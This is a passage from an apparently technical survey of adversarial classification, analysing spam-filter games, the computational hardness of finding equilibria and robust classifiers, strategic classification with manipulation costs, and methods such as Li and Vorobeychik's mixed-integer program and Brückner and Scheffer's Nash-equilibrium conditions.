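The adversary has a matching set of conditions. All of them are linear in the probabilities, so finding a correlated equilibrium means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Computers can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, but this one has an unknown for every cell of the payoff table, so the running time is still doubly exponential in the number of features.

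### A theorem for all-or-nothing costs

The 2004 paper has one positive result about equilibria. Suppose that for any two items x and x′, the adversary either can change x into x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot make the change at all. The game then always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of items. Dalvi and colleagues omitted the proof for lack of space.

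The number of items grows exponentially with the number of features. If the number of steps were the cube of the number of items, the algorithm would need 512 steps for three features, about a billion for ten and about 10^27 for thirty.

The three-word game fits the theorem if we forbid the adversary to add two words, which it never finds worthwhile anyway. This game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so the theorem must allow mixed (randomised) ones. John Nash had proved by 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a mixed equilibrium, so the theorem adds only the running time. Nash's result also answers part of a question that Dalvi and colleagues list as open, which is when adversarial classification has equilibria. With finitely many items, an equilibrium always exists if the players may randomise. Existence is in doubt only for deterministic strategies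 or for infinite games, such as those with continuous features.

### What is easy once the table exists

Four separate difficulties make an equilibrium hard to compute: the size of the strategy sets, the general complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium, the nesting of one optimisation inside another, and the need for probabilities that nobody knows. To separate them, suppose that we already have the whole payoff table.

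If the game is zero-sum, a linear program then finds an equilibrium. The classifier looks for probabilities p(C) that give it the highest guaranteed utility v:

maximise v subject to Σ_C p(C) · U_C(C, A) ≥ v for every A

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. A zero-sum game with a table the size of the three-word game's would need 257 unknowns and 864 of these constraints.

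The best mixture to commit to is also easy to compute if the leader knows the follower's payoffs, even when the game is not zero-sum. In Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method, the classifier solves one linear program for each of the adversary's strategies. Each program finds the mixture with the highest payoff for the classifier among those to which that strategy is a best response. The classifier then commits to the best mixture found, assuming that the adversary breaks ties in the classifier's favour. The three-word game would require 864 small programs. The method works only if there is one type of follower. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best mixture is NP-hard if the adversary may be any of several types with different payoffs.

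Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. The algorithm does not reduce the number of variables, which would still be at least 2^1024 for ten words.

### Nash equilibrium and the other end of the path

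Nash equilibria of games that are not zero-sum are hard to find even when the full payoff table is known. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find.

A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem of the following kind. A huge collection of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow leading into each point and at most one leading out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. We know one point where a path begins. That path must have another end, and the task is to find it or an end of any other path. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but the number of points can be exponential in the length of the program. Following the path from its known start always works, but it may take exponentially many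 steps.

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. A computer can quickly check a proposed equilibrium, so if P = NP it could also quickly find one. But PPAD problems might be easy even if P ≠ NP. The usual proofs of NP-hardness do not apply here, because they concern questions whose answer may be no, and a game always has an equilibrium.

An equilibrium that meets an additional requirement may not exist. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives a player at least a given utility. The same problem is easier for correlated equilibria because it can be solved as a linear program.

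The designer of a filter may well need to know more than one equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that if a game has several equilibria and each player picks its strategy from a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for either player. They therefore advise playing a Nash strategy only if the equilibrium is unique, the adversary plays it too, and the adversary has no information about the filter before acting.

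### One optimisation inside another

If the adversary can see the filter, the designer has to solve a problem of this form:

maximise U_C(C, A) over C, where A is a best response to C

The designer's problem is a bilevel program. To compute a filter's payoff, the designer must first solve the adversary's problem for that filter. The adversary's response can also change abruptly when the filter changes only slightly.

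Suppose the operators of the three-word filter make "meeting" count less in a message's favour by gradually raising its contribution to the log-odds from −1.61. At −0.67, with the rest of the filter unchanged, one added word still gets every flagged spam through, and the filter's utility stays at −0.275. At −0.65, adding "meeting" no longer gets a message with only "free" past the filter. The filter then catches 57.6% of spam, and its utility jumps to 0.136 even though it flags 8% of innocent mail instead of 5%. A search that made small adjustments and kept the ones that helped would find no improvement before the jump.

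Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Ordinary linear programs are easy to solve, but in a bilevel program the follower's optimisation can force the leader into yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest y that is at most x and at most 1 − x. Then y is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only if x is 0 or 1. If the leader's objective includes a large enough penalty for any y above zero, the leader has to choose one of those two values. A linear bilevel program can therefore express integer programs such as the one for the adversary's minimum-cost disguise.

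The usual methods replace the follower's problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Brückner and Scheffer note that these methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum. For filters, choosing the best fixed classifier can be NP-hard when modification costs have no particular structure.

### Training a robust network

A similar nesting makes it hard to train a neural network that resists manipulation. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's task with the designer's for ReLU networks, which combine additions, multiplications by constants, and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker may move an input up to a fixed distance to change the network's prediction. The designer wants parameters that prevent this.

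Deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete. An attack needs only one altered input that works, which anyone can check by running the network. But the designer needs parameters that hold up against every altered input within the allowed distance, so checking a proposed set of parameters means proving that no attack exists, which may take very long.

Marro and Lombardi proved that the designer's problem of training a robust network is complete for the class Σ₂^P, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. Σ₂^P consists of the problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check quickly if it could solve any NP problem in one step. Researchers widely believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP. If so, robust training is, in the worst case, strictly harder than attacking.

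The proof starts from logical formulas with two groups of true-or-false variables. The question is whether some setting of the first group gives the required result for every setting of the second. Marro and Lombardi build a network that computes the formula, with the first group as its parameters and the second as its input. The designer sets one group and the attacker sets the other. A network that gave the same answer to everything would be trivially robust, so the problem also includes a test of which parameters are valid. (The printed definition says that validity should imply robustness, but it needs both conditions to hold, or any invalid setting would count as a solution.)

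The paper uses this asymmetry to explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. It may be part of the reason, but the networks in the proof are artificial, and the theorem does not show that the networks people train are as difficult. Attackers also have the advantage of being able to probe a finished model and work on one input at a time.

The asymmetry also depends on when the defence runs. Marro and Lombardi describe a classifier that, before answering, attacks each input itself to check whether a small change would alter its prediction. Running this defence is NP-hard, but defeating it with somewhat larger changes is Σ₂^P-hard, so the attacker has the harder problem here.

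Some classifiers other than neural networks are also hard to make robust. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) found that learning a robust classifier whose score can include products of two features is NP-hard in some cases and feasible in others.

### What the hardness results assume

None of these results proves that a fast method is impossible, because if P = NP, finding Nash equilibria from a payoff table, solving linear bilevel programs and training robust networks could all be done in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the P versus NP question soon.

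In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a formula made of clauses with three variables each.

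Some results about equilibria relied on this hypothesis. In 2015, for example, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used it to argue that no polynomial-time method can find an equilibrium close to the best one for the players. That argument no longer holds, but its conclusion may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

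The PPAD-completeness, NP-hardness and Σ₂^P results do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The new algorithm gives no new result for subset sum, a close relative of the knapsack problem that arises in finding the adversary's minimum-cost disguise. It has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

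### Probabilities nobody knows

Dalvi and colleagues also object that the payoff table needed to compute an equilibrium depends on the probability of every possible item, and neither player knows these probabilities. Faster algorithms would not solve this problem. With ten words, each class has 1,023 separate probabilities to estimate, while the Ling-Spam dataset has only 481 spams.

Naive Bayes needs only ten probabilities per class because it assumes the words are independent. An equilibrium computed from those probabilities is an equilibrium of the model, which may differ from the real game wherever that assumption fails.

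Recent theory suggests that lack of data is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for a designer who does not need an equilibrium. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) considers a learner who must guard against every change the adversary is allowed to make. The learner must perform nearly as well as the best classifier in a fixed family, but may choose one from outside it. The paper proves that, up to a constant factor, the learner needs no more examples in the worst case than it would with no adversary. The learner does not have to estimate the probability of every item or the adversary's costs. However, the guarantee is for the worst allowed change, even if no spammer would find it worthwhile.

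The computation can be hard even with enough examples. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) assumes that the learner has a procedure for finding the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples and their altered versions. For neural networks, finding that classifier is the kind of nested problem that Marro and Lombardi showed to be hard. In practice, engineers approximate this procedure with adversarial training.

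Even if perfect data and unlimited computing power made it possible to compute an equilibrium, the adversary might not play its equilibrium strategy. Dalvi and colleagues thought it highly unrealistic to assume that a spammer plays optimally, and noted that standard game theory gives no guidance against an opponent who doesn't. Partly for this reason, they studied a sequence of best responses instead.

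### What structure can change

A hardness result means only that some games in a class are difficult. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches." For example, measuring exactly how far an input must move before a network changes its prediction is NP-hard, but in Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small image classifiers, a pool of seven quick attacks overestimated the distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

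The spam game has structure that simplifies both players' mixed strategies. A mixed strategy for the three-word filter assigns a probability to each of 256 rules, but the players' utilities depend only on how likely the filter is to flag each of the eight kinds of message, so two mixtures with the same eight detection probabilities are interchangeable. The adversary has 864 strategies, but its mixture matters only through how often it turns each kind of spam into each version within its budget. There are 20 such pairs, including those that leave the message unchanged.

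The game can also be converted into a constant-sum game with the same equilibria, so a linear program can find one. Multiplying the adversary's utilities by 4/3 changes none of its choices and makes a delivered spam worth 2 to the adversary, exactly what the classifier loses by missing it. The conversion then adds the classifier's losses from false positives to the adversary's payoff, and the adversary's rescaled spending on words to the classifier's payoff. The two payoffs now always add up to the same total, and every best response stays the same because each player has gained an amount that only the other player controls.

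This works for any modification costs, not just all-or-nothing ones, as long as measuring features is free. The program's size is polynomial in the number of items, so neither the triply exponential search nor the PPAD-completeness of general games applies.

With 1,000 words there would still be about 10^301 detection probabilities, so a realistic filter needs further restrictions. In some games the classifier only needs to consider rules that compare a single score with a threshold. Brückner and Scheffer instead let the adversary move items freely in a continuous feature space, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance. If the adversary's loss function is also smooth and convex, the adversary's best response changes smoothly with the filter instead of jumping. Standard software can then find a filter that no small adjustment would improve, though a very different filter may be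 better.

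## Choosing a fixed classifier that the adversary will see

When the classifier leads, its operators publish one deterministic rule, the adversary sees it and plays a best response, and the operators choose the rule with that response in mind. We can find the best such rule for the three-word filter by hand. The spammer never adds more than one word to a message, so the filter catches a spam only if it flags that message and every version of it with one more word. Let c be the share of spam it catches after the spammer has responded, and q the share of innocent mail it flags. Its average utility is

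0.5 × [c − (1 − c)] + 0.5 × [(1 − q) − 10q] = c − 5.5q

Messages without "free" are not worth flagging. Each kind makes up at least 18% of innocent mail, so flagging it would cost at least 0.99, and all four kinds together contain only 20% of spam. That leaves 16 possible rules for the four kinds of message with "free", including these:

| Messages flagged | Spam caught | Innocent mail flagged | Utility |
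|---|---|---|---|
| "free" without "meeting" (the original filter) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.275 |
| "free" with "meeting" (the corrected filter) | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.195 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "free", except when all three words are present | 0.576 | 0.08 | 0.136 |
| every message with "free" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The best rule flags every message that contains "free", as does the filter retrained on every past disguise. Its utility of 0.25 is well below the original filter's 0.445 with no adversary, but the spammer cannot reduce it, whatever the cost of adding words. The operators may still lose some utility if they misjudge that cost, because the original filter would do better if disguises were unprofitable.

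### Planning for the next attack instead of the last one

Once this rule is in place, the spammer sends everything unaltered. The two kinds of message that contain both "free" and "meeting" then have spam odds far below the threshold. A filter that best responds to the most recent mail would stop flagging them, which would restart the cycle of disguise and correction.

A leader keeps flagging these two kinds of message. This catches only 8% of spam and blocks 5% of innocent mail, a direct loss of 0.195, but it also removes any reason to disguise the other 72% of spam that contains "free". The operators therefore have to judge a rule by the mail it will lead to, even if some of its decisions look wrong on the mail they receive.

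The literature on performative prediction makes the same distinction. Its stable models, which retraining does not change, correspond to Nash equilibria. The leader's choice corresponds to a performatively optimal model, which performs best when each model is evaluated on the data that results from deploying it.

Stable models can also be hard to find. Repeated retraining converges if a quantity ρ is below 1, where ρ grows with how strongly the data change in response to the model and shrinks as the loss function becomes more sharply curved. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that if ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with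 the model.

### When honest people adapt too

People other than spammers also respond to published rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In their game, the classifier (the "Jury") publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. A person with features x (the "Contestant") can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. The person's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person the rule would reject changes to the lowest-cost accepted y if that cost is less than 2. The classifier's payoff is the probability that its decision matches the correct one for the person's original features.

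All mistakes count equally here, unlike in the spam game. More importantly, deserving people can also change their features. A stricter spam filter blocks more innocent email because that email doesn't change, but a good applicant can respond to a stricter rule by meeting it.

Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 200 books, and parents would pay up to the price of 100 books for a place. The school should then ask for 300. Families with between 200 and 300 books will buy enough to reach 300, families with fewer than 200 won't find it worthwhile, and the school will admit exactly the children it wanted. The families who buy books bear the cost, because they already qualified and need the extra books only to prove it.

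### Why separable costs lead to thresholds

The school's problem is easy because its costs are separable, meaning that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives every set of features a price. Moving to a more expensive set costs the difference in price, and moving to a cheaper one costs nothing. (The general definition also requires that everyone has at least one option that costs nothing.)

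Take any rule f, and let s be the lowest value of c₂(y) among the feature sets that it accepts. A person with features x can get accepted for less than 2 exactly when

c₁(x) > s − 2

Nothing else about the rule affects who is accepted. The classifier can therefore replace f with the rule that accepts everyone whose c₂(y) is at least s, and the same people will be accepted. With 1,000 possible sets of features, the classifier then has to compare at most 1,001 thresholds instead of 2^1000 rules.

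The learning algorithm of Hardt and colleagues takes m labelled examples, computes who would get in at each of at most m + 1 candidate thresholds, and keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes. They prove that with enough examples its accuracy comes close to the best any published rule could achieve. Their bound requires about 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of that best with 95% confidence, although choosing a single threshold should need far fewer in practice.

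The guarantee holds even if the distinction between deserving and undeserving people is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. People's responses to a published rule obscure the fine details of that distinction, so no such rule could use them. But the best achievable accuracy may be poor. If the price of a person's features is barely related to what they deserve, no threshold on that price will separate people well.

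The three-word filter's costs are not separable. If they were, two messages could swap destinations without changing the total cost, as long as all the costs were positive. Changing "free" to "free, meeting" and "thanks" to "thanks, meeting" costs 2 in total, but the swap would require deleting "free" from one message and "thanks" from the other, which is impossible.

### Costs without this structure

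A cost function may also be the minimum of several separable ones, as when people can improve their features by k different routes. The classifier then needs a threshold for each route, and with m examples the algorithm tries every combination in time proportional to m^k. For 1,000 examples and three routes, there are about a billion combinations. (The printed algorithm counts a person as accepted only if all k routes work, although the derivation shows that one is enough.) Any cost function on a finite set of n items can be written as the minimum of separable ones, but it may take as many as n² of them.

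Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. The costs in their proof form a metric, so a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and only the moves that cost 1.5 are worth making to gain acceptance, so each person can reach only a few neighbouring positions.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a population of such people:

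1. Each pair of clauses in the formula becomes a group of deserving people. The classifier cannot accept them where they stand, because a very large undeserving group could move to the same place.
2. It can accept them at a neighbouring position, which represents a choice of one variable (or its negation) from each of the two clauses to make true. The two choices must not contradict each other.
3. Every such choice also has its own group of undeserving people, who can move to any accepted position that uses it.
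4. The sizes of the groups are set so that accepting anyone pays only if every pair involving a given clause uses the same choice for it. Fewer undeserving people then get in. This is possible exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the whole formula.

The problem stays hard even when every person's correct label is known, so more data would not help. However, the theorem concerns methods whose error must shrink as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast method that always comes within a fixed margin, such as 1%, of the best rule.

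A common response to NP-hardness is to settle for a local optimum, which here is a rule that can't be improved by changing a single decision. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of problems in which a search by small improvements always ends but may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a fast method of any kind for the hardest problems in this class.

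### What happens when the costs are wrong

Hardt and colleagues tested their threshold method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They used 15 features and assigned a rough cost to changing each one. Removing a web link has a high cost for a spammer who wants people to click on it, while adding words has a low cost. They describe the exact numbers as "rather arbitrary".

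They then deliberately gave the method the wrong costs. It trained on weights with random noise added, while the true costs included a squared-distance term that no separable function can express. They also varied how far people were willing to move. The method beat a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that made no allowance for manipulation, even when people moved only a little and the assumed weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the real ones.

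Mixing the SVM's weights into the assumed costs often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to manipulation. At one extreme of this mixture, the rule is the SVM with a shifted threshold. A designer with a good existing classifier may therefore get part of the benefit by moving its threshold.

The assumed cost function adds up all the changes before replacing a negative total with zero, so a spammer could offset the cost of removing a link by giving up some followers. The squared-distance term heavily penalizes such trades, so the experiment at least partly tests this weakness. More seriously, all the responses were simulated, and genuine reviewers in the model can adjust their reviews to pass. If they do not do so in practice, a stricter threshold will reject more of them and the method's accuracy will probably be lower.

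### Newer results for known costs

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids trades between features by charging for each increase separately. Suppose a linear rule gives feature i the weight w_i, raising that feature by one unit costs α_i, and acceptance is worth β. The cheapest way to raise a score is to put all the effort into the feature with the highest ratio w_i/α_i. The most that anyone can profitably add to their score is therefore

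β × max (w_i/α_i)

This amount is the same for everyone, so the classifier can raise its threshold by that much and accept the same people it would have accepted if nobody had changed anything. The paper proves that no linear rule does better against people who respond than the rule with the fewest errors on unaltered data, shifted in this way, so the designer doesn't have to solve the nested optimisation problem. The calculation is harder if the changes really improve people, as when a student studies more, because the best rule then depends on labels that the designer can see only after deployment.

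Most work in this field has used linear classifiers. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) says this is because they are simple and have a formula for each person's best response. With other classifiers, even the number of examples a designer needs may be unclear.

*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) studies the effective rule, which maps people's original features to the decisions they get after responding to the published rule. If the published rule is linear, the effective rule is too. Other families of rules can become simpler or more complex, but the paper finds that their complexity usually stays the same or increases. A more complex family generally needs more training examples. The paper conjectures that when costs are given by a norm (a standard measure of distance), any family that is learnable without strategic behaviour remains learnable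 with it.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that simple costs do not guarantee this in general. In its example, a very simple family of rules becomes impossible to learn once people respond, even though everyone has the same simple costs and knows the classifier. The threshold results of Hardt and colleagues therefore depend on the particular form of the costs, and a designer cannot assume that they hold for other simple costs. All these results assume that people respond optimally. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces that assumption with a psychological model of choice.

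### A program for filters with yes-or-no features

In spam filtering, each word is either present or absent, and innocent senders do not adapt. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) look for the best linear filter in this setting. They treat each spam in the training data as the message a particular spammer would ideally send. Like the spammer in the 2004 game, that spammer responds with the lowest-cost disguise that fits a budget.

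A linear filter flags a message x if the total of its word weights, w·x, is positive. The designer chooses the weights w to minimise

α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ‖w‖₁

The first sum covers innocent messages and the second covers spam, where F(x; w) is the version of x that the spammer sends in response to the filter. The hinge loss ℓ is zero if a score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The number α sets the relative importance of false positives and missed spam. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so the filter ignores the words with zero weight.

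The difficulty is that F changes with w. Li and Vorobeychik turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables are yes-or-no choices and others can take any value. For each possible disguise, a yes-or-no variable records whether it passes the filter. Others record which disguise each spammer picks, and a constraint states that the chosen disguise costs no more than any other that passes. (The program as printed in their 2018 paper does not also require the chosen disguise to pass. Without this, the program could assume that a spammer picks a cheaper disguise that fails.)

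With 1,000 words, there are far too many disguises to list. The method therefore adds them only as it needs them:

1. Start with a small random set of disguises and find the best filter against them.
2. Compute each spammer's best disguise against that filter.
3. Add any new disguises to the program and solve it again.
4. Stop when no spammer has a new disguise.

To reduce the number of spammers it has to consider, the method groups similar spam messages into about 100 clusters and uses the average of each. In the experiments, 80 to 100 clusters were enough to get close to the lowest error. Because the method relies on clusters and an approximate search for disguises, the final filter may not be optimal.

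This procedure resembles the retraining method that Li and Vorobeychik published later, which also keeps every disguise it has found. In the program, each spammer sends only the best disguise against the filter being considered, whereas retraining penalises a filter for missing any disguise in the collection, including ones that no spammer would now choose. When retraining stops, the collection contains every spammer's best response to the final filter, so the training loss is at least as large as the loss under attack. Li and Vorobeychik use this to prove that the method minimises an upper bound on the loss of the best possible filter. Discarding old disguises or giving them less weight would remove the guarantee. In their tests, retraining did nearly as well as the program and handled thousands of features, while the program could handle only dozens.

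### Swapping one word for another

Lowd and Meek measured the cost of a disguise by adding up the changes to individual words. Li and Vorobeychik point out that a spammer can often replace a word with another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance". They call this feature cross-substitution. Their cost function groups such words and counts only the lowest-cost replacement within each group. In tests on Enron email, allowing these substitutions greatly reduced the cost of a disguise, especially when the groups were large.

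The same trick would defeat the rule that flags every message with "free". If the spammer could replace the word with "complimentary" for less than 1.5, and the filter did not check for that word, all spam would get through and the filter would still block 10% of innocent mail. Its utility would fall from 0.25 to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.55. The rule is safe only if the filter's list of words covers every way of making the same offer.

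Designers usually remove less informative words to keep a filter from overfitting its training data. Li and Vorobeychik measured how this affects evasion, using naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network. When spammers could respond, the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to be higher than on unaltered data. Each word the designer removes gives spammers another possible replacement for a word the filter still checks.

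Their simplest remedy is to treat each group of interchangeable words as one feature, which is present if any word in the group appears. This often did better than the leader-follower method of Brückner and Scheffer on the Enron email, but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The mixed-integer program had the lowest error on both collections and on a set of web advertisements. It also used more features as the adversary became stronger.

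These comparisons favour the program because the test adversary followed the model the program was built for, whereas Brückner and Scheffer's method assumes smooth changes to continuous features. The results are good evidence that a designer should model word substitutions if spammers use them, but they do not show how either method would perform against real spammers.

### Letting the adversary move first

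Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reverse the order of moves. Their adversary first chooses a transformation T, which changes the distribution of all the malicious items. The classifier sees the result and responds with its best rule, h_T. If g(T, x) is the profit from an altered item x that gets through, the adversary chooses T to maximise

W(T) = ∫ g(T, x) · f_T(x) dx

where the integral covers the items that h_T passes and f_T is the distribution of malicious items after the change. More extreme changes may get more items through but earn less from each.

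This integral rarely has a simple formula, so the method estimates it by drawing random altered items and averaging the profit from those that pass. It searches for the best T with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a change that makes T worse to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. For naive Bayes with many features, a faster approximation chooses the best change to each feature separately.

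The main purpose is to choose features that will still be useful after the adversary has adapted. In one simulation, each of three features has a bell-shaped distribution in both classes, and half the items are malicious. The initial error rates below follow from those distributions:

| Distance between class averages | Adversary's cost per unit of change | Initial error | Error after both players respond |
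|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The feature that best separates the classes before the adversary acts becomes the worst choice afterward, because the adversary can change it at no cost. The feature with the highest cost to change is not the best choice either, because it separates the classes less well even before any changes.

Combinations of features can deteriorate even more. In a simulation where 30% of items were malicious, one pair of features had an initial error of 2.3% and an estimated error of 29.7% after the adversary adapted, close to the 30% error of a classifier that passed everything. Another pair's error rose only from 7.7% to 12.5%.

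Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the approximation to 5,850 loan applications from an online lender. A naive Bayes classifier identified good and bad loans with 89.95% accuracy on the initial data. When applicants could change every feature for free, accuracy fell to between 61% and 62%. When five features, including credit score, cost $500 per level to improve, accuracy was 72.28%, and it was similar for penalties from $300 to $600. A classifier using only the half of the features that individually held up best against manipulation reached 70.92%.

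These figures suggest that preparing for the worst case would make the lender too cautious. However, many of the "bad" applications were artificial. The lender had removed them for various reasons, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues lowered their credit scores, tripled their debt ratios and cut their incomes to a third. This probably made the initial accuracy higher than it would be on real defaults.

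Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the adversary moves first. The adversary would have to reveal how future data will differ before the classifier is chosen, which would leave only an ordinary learning problem. In their view, this contradicts the basic idea of an adversarial setting, in which a spammer can test messages against the filter before sending them. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues argue that the classifier's operators do decide first, since they choose the features and the type of classifier before the game starts. Within the game they only adjust its parameters, which they can do after seeing the new data.

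Who commits first makes a large difference in the three-word game. Suppose the spammer has to commit first and treat all messages of the same kind alike. The operators would correct the filter for any disguise, so the spammer does best to leave its messages unaltered. The operators respond with the original filter and earn 0.445, while the spammer earns 0.42 per spam. When the operators commit to a filter first, they earn 0.25 and the spammer earns 0.3 per spam. Both players would be better off if the spammer committed first, but a spammer who can change its messages after seeing the filter has not committed, and would respond to the original filter by adding "meeting".

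## Equilibria when the classifier is linear and losses are smooth

In the three-word game, a word is either in a message or not, and a message either passes or does not, so a tiny change to the filter can let all the spam through. Brückner and colleagues make both of these gradual. Their classifier gives each message x a score w·x, where w is a vector with one weight per feature, and flags the message if the score is positive. The adversary can move each training message x_i to any point x_i′ in the feature space, at a cost that grows with the squared distance. Each player has its own loss function, ℓ_C or ℓ_A, and tries to minimise its own total cost:

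θ_C = Σ c_i · ℓ_C(w·x_i′, y_i) + (ρ_C/2) · ‖w‖²

θ_A = Σ a_i · ℓ_A(w·x_i′, y_i) + (ρ_A/2n) · Σ ‖x_i′ − x_i‖²

The sums run over the n training messages, and y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for innocent mail. The positive numbers c_i and a_i measure how much message i matters to the classifier and the adversary, and each set adds up to 1. The last term in θ_C penalises large weights, because the altered training messages are only a guess at future mail. The last term in θ_A is the modification cost, which penalises changes more heavily when ρ_A is larger.

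The adversary in this game represents all senders, including legitimate ones, who also lose when a filter blocks their mail. In the main version, its loss for a message with score z is log(1 + e^z), whether the message is spam or innocent. The classifier's loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for spam and log(1 + e^z) for innocent mail. The two players therefore have opposed interests over spam and the same interest over innocent mail.

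Squared distance is a crude model of what spammers can do. If the three-word filter faced this kind of adversary, the smallest change that would bring a message with only "free" down to the threshold would be to remove 24% of "free" and add 15% of "meeting" and 7% of "thanks". A real spammer can't add or remove a fraction of a word, and the original spammer could not delete "free" at all. Brückner and colleagues accept that treating such features as continuous will typically make a filter more defensive than it needs to be, though still less so than preparing for the worst case.

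### Moving at the same time

Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is sensible only if the players act at the same time, they know each other's costs and options, each tries to minimise their own cost, and the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They use a two-step mathematical argument to determine whether the last condition holds.

The first step is a lemma stating that at least one equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. Both losses must be convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score. Both penalty terms must be strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and twice continuously differentiable. Each player's set of possible actions must be convex, closed and bounded.

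Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to each action of the other, and that response changes continuously with the other's action. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium without randomisation, in which each player's action is the best response to the other's. The three-word game has no such equilibrium because its spammer can't partly add a word.

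### When there is only one equilibrium

The second step is a theorem that gives three further conditions for the equilibrium to be unique.

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score: ℓ_C″(z, y) = ℓ_A″(z, y).
- The penalties are large enough: ρ_C · ρ_A > τ² · Σ c_i a_i / (λ_C λ_A). Here λ_C and λ_A are the smallest curvatures of the two penalty terms before multiplying by ρ_C and ρ_A, and τ is the largest possible value of ½ |ℓ_C′(z, y) + ℓ_A′(z, y)|.
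- Either both players care equally about each message (c_i = a_i), or the cost of altering one message does not depend on how the adversary alters the others.

The logistic losses above meet the first condition and the squared distance meets the third. For these losses, τ is below 1, λ_C is 1 and λ_A is 1/n. If all messages count equally, the second condition holds whenever ρ_C · ρ_A ≥ 1. The smaller the adversary's penalty for changing messages, the more strongly the classifier has to penalise large weights to meet this condition.

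For spam, half the sum of the two slopes never reaches ½, because the slopes have opposite signs. It can approach 1 only for innocent mail, where the players want the same thing but can still fail to coordinate. Take a single innocent message with one feature, which starts at 0, and let ρ_C = ρ_A = 0.1. Both players want a negative score. In one equilibrium, the weight is 1.48 and the adversary moves the feature to −1.48. In another, the signs are reversed. Either way, the score is −2.2 and each player's cost is 0.22. (In a third equilibrium, the weight and the feature are both 0.) If the players aim for different equilibria of the first two, the score is +2.2, the filter blocks the message, and each player's cost is 2.41.

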